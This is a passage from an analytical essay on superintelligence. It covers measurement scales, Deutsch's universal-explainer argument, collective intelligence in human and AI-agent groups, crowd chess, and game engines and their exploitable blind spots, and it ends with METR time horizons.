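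On that index, progress looks like a fairly straight line, but on a graph of time horizons it looks explosive. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. According to the essay, the two graphs show essentially the same progress with different vertical axes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

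If scores only rank systems, they can be rescaled in any way that preserves the order. Suppose four successive systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Replacing each score *x* with 2ˣ gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the order but turns steady growth into exponential growth. A claim that machine intelligence doubles every year, or that a system is ten times as intelligent as a person, is neither true nor false until someone defines a unit. Temperature had the same problem until thermodynamics provided a unit, and intelligence has no comparable theory.

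Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without a single scale, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) replies that arguments for an explosion need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that ordinary concepts do. They may not need even that, because Good's argument is about the ability to design machines, which can be measured by how long a design takes. If the first system takes twelve months to design a successor, and each later design takes half as long as the one before, the first four designs are finished after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months. The whole series would take no more than two years, unless work that has to happen in real time stopped the intervals from shrinking.

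If intelligence is not one quantity, we can no longer assume in this argument that a machine's other abilities improve at the same rate as its ability to design AI. A machine might be far better than people at designing AI without being far better at medicine, persuasion or war, so superiority in each of these fields needs its own evidence.

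## The view that human reasoning has no superior

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that a machine could understand things no person ever could, a possibility that does not depend on intelligence having a single scale. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, meaning that a person can come to understand whatever can be explained. On this view, a machine could think faster than people and remember more, but it could not have a better kind of understanding.

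The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passage. Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, got him to spell out the reasoning, which comes to this:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
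2. Tools can give people as much speed and memory as any other mind has.
3. No explanation requires special hardware that an ordinary computer couldn't imitate.
4. The world is explicable, and a realm that only superhumans could explain would be no better than the supernatural.
5. So people can understand whatever any mind can.

This view relies heavily on an analogy with computers. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can imitate any other computer, given enough time and storage. No one knows how to build a computer that can compute things a universal computer can't. Deutsch thinks that human ancestors made a similar jump in their ability to explain things, and that no higher level of this ability exists.

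### What "enough time" leaves out

Universality leaves out how long a computation takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares the possible difference in time to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Suppose a teacher has to divide *n* children between two rooms so that no two who fight are together. The teacher could try every division, but there are 2ⁿ of them, since each child can go in either room. A faster method is to put one child in the first room, everyone that child fights with in the second, everyone they fight with in the first, and so on, starting again with any child left over. If this ever puts two who fight in the same room, no division works. This method takes at most *n*² checks, because the teacher compares each child with the others only once. The table shows how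 long each method takes if the teacher tries one division, or makes one check, every second.

| Children | Better method, *n*² | Trying everything, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 7 minutes | 12 days |
| 30 | 15 minutes | 34 years |
| 40 | 27 minutes | 35,000 years |
| 100 | 3 hours | 4 × 10²² years |

Trying every possibility becomes impractical at about 30 children, the size of an ordinary class, because it would take the teacher about 34 years. A computer a billion times as fast could handle only 60 children in that time, while the better method would let the teacher handle 60 by hand in an hour. Two minds can therefore both be universal and still differ enormously in what they can do, and extra speed may not close the gap.

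Deutsch has a good reply, which is that anyone can learn the better method in five minutes. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that people "work from understanding" rather than ticking off all the options. This answers the objection wherever a quick method exists and people can learn it. If no quick method exists, a superintelligence can't use one either. With three rooms instead of two, for example, nobody knows a method that takes only *n*² steps, or any other fixed power of *n*, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

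That leaves methods and explanations too long for a person to learn. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. Universality doesn't imply that every explanation is shorter than that or could be made so. Deutsch accepts limits of this kind, but counts them only as limits of speed and memory. He told Patel that some route-planning problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

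Whether differences in speed are "mere" depends on what understanding is. Aaronson points out that most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but can't quickly find the prime factors of 1,591, although both answers express the same fact. He suggests that knowing something, such as Spanish or the rules of bridge, often means having a method that answers many questions in a reasonable time. If understanding is like this, a mind that is slow enough at a subject doesn't understand it, so some differences in speed are also differences in understanding.

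Arguments about what is possible in principle can also allow for machines that could never be built. Aaronson imagines a table that lists a person's next reply after every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to talk exactly like that person, but the table would not fit inside the observable universe. He concludes that anyone who thinks computers could never pass for people has to argue from the time and memory a computer would need. The same applies to anyone who thinks that no machine could surpass people in any way that matters.

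### A person with better equipment

Deutsch's claim about tools is partly right. Most of mathematics would be impossible without writing, and Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I". But a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. A commenter in the forum discussion says that with an endless notebook and unlimited time they could probably compute a particular value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but couldn't make any sense of the result.

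Deutsch also allows for changes to the brain. He argues that if somebody lacked the part of the brain needed for love or mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals could replace it. This is plausible if the brain is a physical system that a computer can imitate. But if such upgrades count, "people" includes every mind that a person could be turned into, and it becomes almost true by definition that people have no superior. A superintelligence could still be far above everyone without the upgrades.

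The argument is weakest where it moves from a universal brain to universal understanding. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, an ape's brain has the hardware needed to understand quantum theory, yet no ape can learn it. Similarly, a locked games console has a chip that could run any program, but the console accepts only those its maker has approved. People also acquire new ideas by learning, and having universal brains doesn't show that they can learn every idea. Deutsch may be right that human learning has no such restriction, because people can guess at explanations and criticise them without limit, but that is a claim about human psychology and doesn't follow from the theory of computing.

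Patel asked whether American adults who score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could have invented the theory of quantum computing. More than a fifth of adults score at that level, where people struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, their brains are capable of it but they lack the right knowledge and culture. He compared them to a friend who will never want to speak Mandarin enough to learn it. This may be true of many of them, but if any failure to learn can be explained as not wanting to enough, no such failure can count as evidence against his theory.

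A 2026 version of the argument does not rely on universal computers. In this version, intelligence is the ability to resolve conflicts among goals, information and resources, and there are eight ways to do this, such as reallocating resources or reinterpreting information. On this view, a superintelligence with more speed and memory would use these eight methods better than humans do but would have no ninth, so it would still be the same kind of mind.

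But the eight categories are very broad. A chimpanzee that leaves one fruit tree for a fuller one, for example, is reallocating its time. If chimpanzees and people have the same kind of mind in this sense, then two minds of the same kind can differ as much as a chimpanzee's and a person's, and Bostrom's comparison requires only that.

By the same argument, a proof that no mathematician could follow would not be a proof. But mathematicians accept Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. They understand the plan of the proof, although nobody has worked through all the cases by hand.

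### Truths that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think some truths are probably beyond human minds. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, for example, but electrons are not supernatural. Likewise, some other mind might be able to grasp an explanation that ours can't. When Deutsch says that such a limit would make the world inexplicable, he assumes that no mind could explain what people can't, which is the point in dispute.

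Deutsch's best defence is that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. McGinn tries to explain why we can't understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that introspection reveals experiences but not what links them to the brain, while studying the brain reveals cells and signals but no experiences. He infers that some natural property connects the two and that we can't form a concept of it. Closer To Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn approved in June 2026, gives the same view. Deutsch disagrees. Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* quotes him as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", and his examples of things worth understanding include consciousness.

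Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives us some mental abilities likewise rules out others. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze whose turns depend on prime numbers. In reply to Deutsch, he argues that even if people can go on finding better explanations forever, there may be explanations they can never find, just as English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from endless progress that people can understand everything. It is less effective against the argument from universality, because a universal computer, unlike English, can imitate every other system of its kind.

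Dennett (1991) objects in *The Brain and its Boundaries* that monkeys are a poor comparison, because a monkey doesn't understand questions about electrons either and so isn't baffled by them. To make his case, McGinn would need a creature that clearly understood a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn describes an imaginary one, a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has sensed. It could wonder why ice melts but could never think of molecules. Nobody has shown that a real mind is like this. Dennett's objection weakens the case that consciousness is closed to us, but other things could still be closed to us that we never wonder about, as electrons are to monkeys.

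McGinn's argument has another gap. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. For example, we can count the corners and edges of a four-dimensional cube even though nobody can picture one. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, with *n* edges meeting at each. Every edge joins two corners, so there are *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, which for four dimensions gives 16 corners and 32 edges. Similarly, physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, though they find it very hard to make sense of. Our bafflement about consciousness therefore doesn't show that we could never have a correct theory of it.

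History gives some support to the optimists. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that human brains, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space or quantum states. People with much the same brains later understood both, with the help of mathematics, instruments and one another. This is an existence proof that people can reach ideas far from anything their brains evolved to handle, though not that they can reach every idea. Boudry and colleagues don't rule out a limit, but they expect progress to take more and more effort rather than stop abruptly.

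### Whether anyone could test it

Deutsch told Patel that his view is a philosophical theory and that no experiment could prove it wrong. If a machine produced a theory that no person managed to learn, he could always say that people needed more time, more memory or more interest.

The general claim that there are truths we cannot understand is just as hard to refute, because nobody can list all truths and check that people understand each one. Claims about particular questions are easier to test. A good theory of consciousness would prove McGinn wrong about his main example, and earlier claims of this kind have fared badly. McGinn himself says that John Locke now looks mistaken for thinking, in the seventeenth century, that the true science of matter was forever beyond us.

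Evidence could still favour one side. Chomsky thinks that experiments might reveal the limits of human understanding. A more direct approach would be the teaching test for quality superintelligence, in which a machine tries to teach people how it solved a problem that had defeated the experts. If the students kept getting better at answering new questions about the solution, that would suggest that people could understand it given enough time. If they stopped improving early on, and extra years and better teaching made no difference, that would suggest a fixed limit to what people can understand. People have understood some proofs that AI systems found, as Deutsch would expect, but this is weak evidence that they could understand what a much more capable system might find.

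### If Deutsch is right

If people are universal explainers, quality superintelligence in the strict sense is impossible, because no mind could understand anything that people could not also understand with enough time and memory. Speed and collective superintelligence would still be possible, since Deutsch's argument puts no limit on how much faster than a person a machine can be or how many copies of it can run. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence would also still be useful, because it requires only that people can't do the work in practice.

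The difference affects what machines could achieve less than it seems to. Bostrom thinks any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same, as *Superintelligence 5* puts it. Some readers of Deutsch go further. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum writer describes how Deutsch's work on universality, creativity and knowledge persuaded them that the usual case for fearing superintelligence is deeply mistaken. Universality alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't limit how far a fast machine could get ahead of people.

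An observer might not be able to tell the forms apart. Suppose two sealed machines receive the same unsolved problem in the morning and return correct solutions in the evening. One reasoned as a person would, but did a thousand years of thinking in the day. The other used a concept that no person could form. The observer could ask both machines to explain their solutions, but if the first machine's explanation took three hundred years to learn, nobody would live long enough to confirm that a person could understand it.

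## Whether many minds add up to a greater one

If people can understand whatever any mind can, machines could surpass them only through speed, memory and numbers. Numbers are the least certain advantage, because a thousand minds may achieve little more than one, even though they do a thousand times as much thinking.

How much a group gains from adding people depends on the task. Ten people can pick about ten times as many apples as one person. Some problems need only one person to find the answer, as long as the others recognise it. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of finding it, the group's chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. In a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, extra people mostly add handovers where something can go wrong.

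AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, but the formula shows that the answer depends on *p*, the chance that an average physicist would find the theory in a career. If *p* were one in 100,000, ten thousand physicists would have a chance of about 9.5 per cent, and a million would almost certainly succeed. If the theory needed an idea that no average physicist could form, *p* would be zero and adding more physicists would not help. Genewein and colleagues use Einstein to make the opposite point, that he could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

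### Firms and humanity as instances

Large companies are existence proofs that groups can do what no individual could, such as design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But companies are not better than individuals at everything. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, or play great chess at one second a move. Organisations also take a long time to make decisions. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, an employee of the retailer Target can try to stop someone from stealing chewing gum as quickly as anyone could, but the company's own part, arranging for an employee to be there, may have taken months or years.

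Humanity has achieved more than any company. No chip maker, for example, could produce its own lenses, gases, electricity and engineers from nothing. This record is an existence proof of what billions of people can do when only markets, journals and laws connect them, and it shows that a group can get this far without being well organised. It sets only a lower limit on species-level capability, because humanity has never worked together on one task.

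Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that human intelligence is already collective. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better brains. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

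Their history omits the role of individual ability. Language could connect human minds only because human brains can learn it, and chimpanzees raised among people never learned it. Similarly, connecting AI agents may achieve little until each agent is capable enough to take part.

### Crowds against chess champions

Chess allows a direct comparison between a crowd and one expert. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move. He won after 62 moves over four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

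The crowd did so well largely because one person, Irina Krush, organised its analysis. She was 15, the US women's champion, and one of four official advisers. She kept a tree of analysis that collected the ideas and refutations people posted on a bulletin board, and stronger players began to send her theirs. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd chose her recommendation every time, including on the 18th move, when the other three advisers all preferred a different one.

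In 2025 Magnus Carlsen could only draw a chess game against a crowd of more than 143,000 players. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game lasted 32 moves and six weeks, and that the crowd had five coaches. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and it got only 700 fewer votes than the move the crowd played. People cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so on average only about one player in nine voted.

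Other crowds have done worse. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Anatoly Karpov easily won a similar game in 1996. Carlsen drew one in 2002, when he was 11. The crowds won none of these six games, losing four and drawing two.

The games show that tens of thousands of ordinary players can fail to match one exceptional player. They don't measure the effect of numbers alone, because the crowds had expert advice and Kasparov's opponents also used chess programs. A crowd that included Kasparov could have matched him by letting him choose every move, but only if the voters had known to follow him. Much of a group's ability at such tasks depends on finding its best ideas and acting on them, which is what Krush helped her team do.

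### Whether groups have a general ability

Psychologists have tried to measure how well groups work together in general. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in two studies. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. In the other study, of 152 groups of two to five people, it accounted for 44 per cent.

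In the first study, a group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played checkers against a computer. Across both studies, *c* was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) or the smartest member's intelligence (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

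*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, put the difference at a factor of about two.

The pooled analysis is less independent than its size suggests. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same research team and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which disagreed. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt partly or wholly failed. Across eight samples, *c* correlated at 0.26 with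 performance on other tasks, which accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences between groups.

Critics also disagree about what would replace *c*. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta traced about 80 per cent of the differences between groups to their members' IQ. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two factors in their 29 groups, much like the knowledge and reasoning factors that some psychologists distinguish in individuals. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and now favour a model with memory, attention and reasoning components under a general factor. The finding about social sensitivity is also in doubt. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that most healthy adults do well on the test of reading eyes, so the test may not separate them reliably.

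None of this settles whether many minds make a greater one. Woolley and her critics compare groups with other groups, so a high *c* score doesn't show that a group could outperform its own best member. Results from groups of two to six people are also weak evidence about a company of 20,000.

### Why research output per person falls

Science is the largest organised attempt to solve hard problems, and by some measures each scientist now achieves less. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving had risen 18-fold since the 1970s. They also found that productivity per researcher typically falls as a field matures.

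One explanation is that large groups waste most of the effort people add to them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, because scientists can read only a tiny part of what others publish, and concluded that adding scientists now accomplishes roughly nothing.

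Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, replied that the problems themselves get harder. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, needed a piece of graphene with a few wires attached. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking two large, perfect sheets with an insulator between them, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath. The first commenter's view implies that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the second commenter doubted.

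Bloom's estimate can't separate the two explanations, because researchers today face different problems than researchers did in the 1970s. The estimate also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 meant adding about 2,300, while doubling the number on a large modern chip means adding tens of billions. Each researcher therefore adds far more transistors than before, but a smaller percentage of the total.

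To learn how much a group gains from size, researchers would have to give the same problem to groups of different sizes at the same time. This is very expensive with large groups of people but much cheaper with AI agents.

### One AI agent or several

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experimental configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator handed out work and checked it. In the third, agents debated until they agreed. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Single agents got more steps, so that they had about as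 much total computation as the teams.

These are the changes in success rate relative to a single agent:

| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63 per cent. The single agent had to search news and company filings one after another, while a team could search them at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary,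 and the messages between agents used computation that the team needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a rough rule, since their statistical model explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design for 87 per cent of the configurations they had held back. They report that teams whose agents worked alone amplified errors 17.2-fold, against 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the work, but these figures measure extra computation caused by failures of coordination. The team designs failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

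A later experiment was even less favourable to teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same budget of tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, against 38.0 for a pair of debaters and 37.6 for agents working in sequence. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

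They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C* and pass on. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue, but it can't add one that was not in the original. An ideal reader of *C* therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. Real models are not ideal readers and often overlook facts in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can win when this problem is serious enough.

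*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a rival proof, by Tang and colleagues, that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets deeper. Both results can hold, because a single agent becomes less accurate over a long job, while every handover risks losing something. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake on its first step, 0.2 per cent on its second, and so on as its notes get longer. In a team, each agent takes only five steps, so the chance of a mistake returns to 0.1 per cent with each new agent, but each handover fails 5 per cent of the time.

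| Steps in the task | One agent succeeds | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% |
| 50 | 27% | 54% |

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* calculates how long a job must be before splitting it between agents is worthwhile, using measurements from single-agent runs and from paired runs with and without a handover on a task of reconciling accounts. If an agent handled long jobs better, a job would have to be longer before splitting it helped, so findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. The newest models that Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

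Equal budgets are also an odd test of whether numbers help. A company with a thousand employees has a thousand times as many working hours as one person, so giving both the same total would mean comparing a full-time employee with a thousand people who each work two hours a year. These experiments show which arrangement uses a fixed amount of computation best. A country of geniuses in a data centre would have far more computation than one agent, and the experiments don't measure how much more it could do.

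### Copies that share memories and mistakes

Groups of AI agents could have advantages over human organisations besides exact copying and shared experience. Copies may have the same goals, which would remove much of the office politics. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk directly to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers, each of whom passes on only a summary.

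The disadvantage is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Voting corrects errors only if the voters err on different questions. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability *ε*. With probability *ρ*, all the copies give the same answer, and otherwise they err independently. As the number of copies grows, the error rate of a majority vote falls towards *ρε* and never goes below it (as long as *ε* is less than one half). If each copy is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong this often:

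| Copies voting | Fully independent errors | Same answer from every copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| 101 | Less than one in a billion | 10.0% |

Going from 11 copies to a million would hardly help in the last column. A checker that could pick out any right answer would not help either when every copy was wrong. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* uses the same floor to compare a crowd of copies with one agent that thinks for longer. If longer thinking cut the single agent's error rate to 5 per cent, that agent would beat any number of these copies.

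People share errors too. Before 1905, nearly every physicist assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone. But people differ in their upbringing, training and interests, while copies differ only in their instructions, their later experience and chance. Developers could make the group more varied by training copies in different specialities or by including models from different companies, though models trained on much the same text will still share some blind spots. Pooling memories reduces variety, because it spreads mistaken beliefs as efficiently as discoveries.

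Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to ASI. They describe automated corporations that divide work among specialists, and markets where agents trade. They argue that human groups gain both from working in parallel and from combining different specialities. Current AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. They call it an open question how far a group of near-identical agents can become more than the sum of its parts.

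Evans and colleagues offer some evidence that one model can supply its own variety of viewpoints. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate internal debates in which distinct perspectives question and correct one another, and that strengthening these debates improves accuracy. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the behavior appeared when training rewarded right answers. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but weaker support for their prediction that the future belongs to societies of agents, because the debates took place inside a single model, where no information is lost in handovers between agents.

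### Whether the proof carries over to machines

If the employees of a large research company were replaced one at a time with machines that did everything their predecessors did, including noticing problems, learning on the job and disagreeing with colleagues, the company could still do what it did before. The company is therefore an existence proof that a group of machines can do what a large company does, provided that machines can fully replace its individual members. The argument requires that the machines vary as much as the people did and can do or direct the physical work. It doesn't apply to a thousand copies of a chatbot that can't retain what it learns from one week to the next.

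Replacing the employees with machines shows only that the machines could equal the company. The DeepMind threshold requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts in about a tenth of the time. Greater speed or better coordination might achieve that, but no existing group does. Matching all of humanity working together is even further from anything observed. Enough machines with greater speed and better communication would probably outdo humanity's actual record, but we infer this from the advantages we assume they have.

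Experiments could narrow the uncertainty. Researchers could give groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same problem, one that takes experts months, with a full computation budget for each agent. If a group *k* times as large works *k*ᵃ times as fast, researchers could estimate *a* for each kind of problem. Repeating the test with identical copies, trained specialists and models from several companies would show how much variety helps, and they could estimate *ρ* by counting how often agents give the same wrong answer. The most informative problems would be those that the best single agent can't solve even with the whole group's computation. If the gains stopped at a few dozen agents, a data centre running a million could work on many problems at once but couldn't solve any that were beyond a few dozen agents.

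## What AI systems have shown so far

AI systems have added to the existence proofs from individual brains, companies and the human species. The earliest AI examples come from board games.

### Game engines and how to beat them

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006, and the gap has widened since. The best engines are now rated about 3,600, some 700 points above the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen. A player who leads by *d* rating points has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 0.98 for 700 points. Carlsen at his peak could therefore expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against such an engine, nearly all from draws.

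Go took longer. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

These programs prove that narrow superhuman ability is possible, but they are not unbeatable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo without playing good Go in general. It let KataGo build a ring-shaped chain of stones, then slowly surrounded it. A group of stones is captured when it has no free points next to it, and KataGo did not detect the danger to a ring-shaped group until it was too late. The amateur Kellin Pelrine learned this trick from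 the program's games, and it gave him his 14 wins out of 15. In 2024 some of the same researchers tried several repairs, including training KataGo against the attack, but new attacking programs beat every repaired version.

Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on how its human opponents are allowed to prepare. It beats every professional who plays it normally but loses to an amateur who has studied its blind spot. By Morris and colleagues' definition, "better than every human", it stopped qualifying when Pelrine learned to exploit that blind spot, though the program had not changed. One could require a system to win only under normal conditions, or to win against opponents who are free to search for its faults. The second requirement is much stricter, and it matters more where people have a reason to look for faults.

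### Whether human-level generality has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* in February 2026 that artificial general intelligence already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, sets out their case together with replies from readers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
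2. It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have it and pocket calculators don't.
3. We credit other people with it because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
4. Current AI systems perform at the level of experts on many such tasks, which is more than we ask of any one person.
5. So, by the standard we apply to one another, they have it too.

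The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the third step. He argues that a big enough look-up table could give all the right replies, and nobody would call it intelligent. He also denies that treating people and machines differently is biased. In his analogy, a glance is usually enough to tell whether something in a grocery was grown, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit.

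If "intelligence" names a kind of process, Maudlin is right that good answers cannot establish it. The definition of AGI as a machine about as able as one person concerns only results, so a lookup table that gave the right answers would meet it. But his point about evidence applies to this definition too. Someone who passes a law exam can probably do other legal work, because few people could pass by memorizing the answers. A model may have read thousands of similar exams, so the same mark is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

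Daniel Story found a different problem with the *Nature* commentary. The commentary bases its definition on the tasks humans can do, but when critics say that some of these tasks need a body, it calls that requirement anthropocentric and argues that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio. Story answers that such an alien might be intelligent and still fail the definition, since it could not do every cognitive task that humans can. This seems correct, and the commentary could fix the problem by limiting its claim to tasks that people can do through a computer.

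A third critic, Will Conner, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. The commentary concedes that current systems mostly act only when a user gives them a task, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An employee who never chose a project could still be as able as a colleague who did, so a system could match one person's ability without having its own goals. But it would need to adapt when a long job goes wrong, which an oracle never has to do.

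Chen and colleagues have a strong case when models are compared with a typical adult on short tasks at a computer. Hardly anybody could match a current model on a tax question, a medical history, a piece of software and a translation from Korean, given an hour for each. The case is much less clear when models are compared with an expert in each subject on jobs that take weeks.

### How long a job AI can finish

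METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then ran the models on the same tasks. They fitted a curve to each model's results,

chance of success = σ(*β* ln(*h*/*t*)),

where *t* is the time the task takes people, σ is again an S-shaped curve, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It says nothing about how long the model itself takes, which is often far less.

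The horizon shrinks quickly if you require more reliability. The chance of success is 80 per cent when *t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, was close to this ratio, with a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent and a quarter of an hour at 80 per cent.

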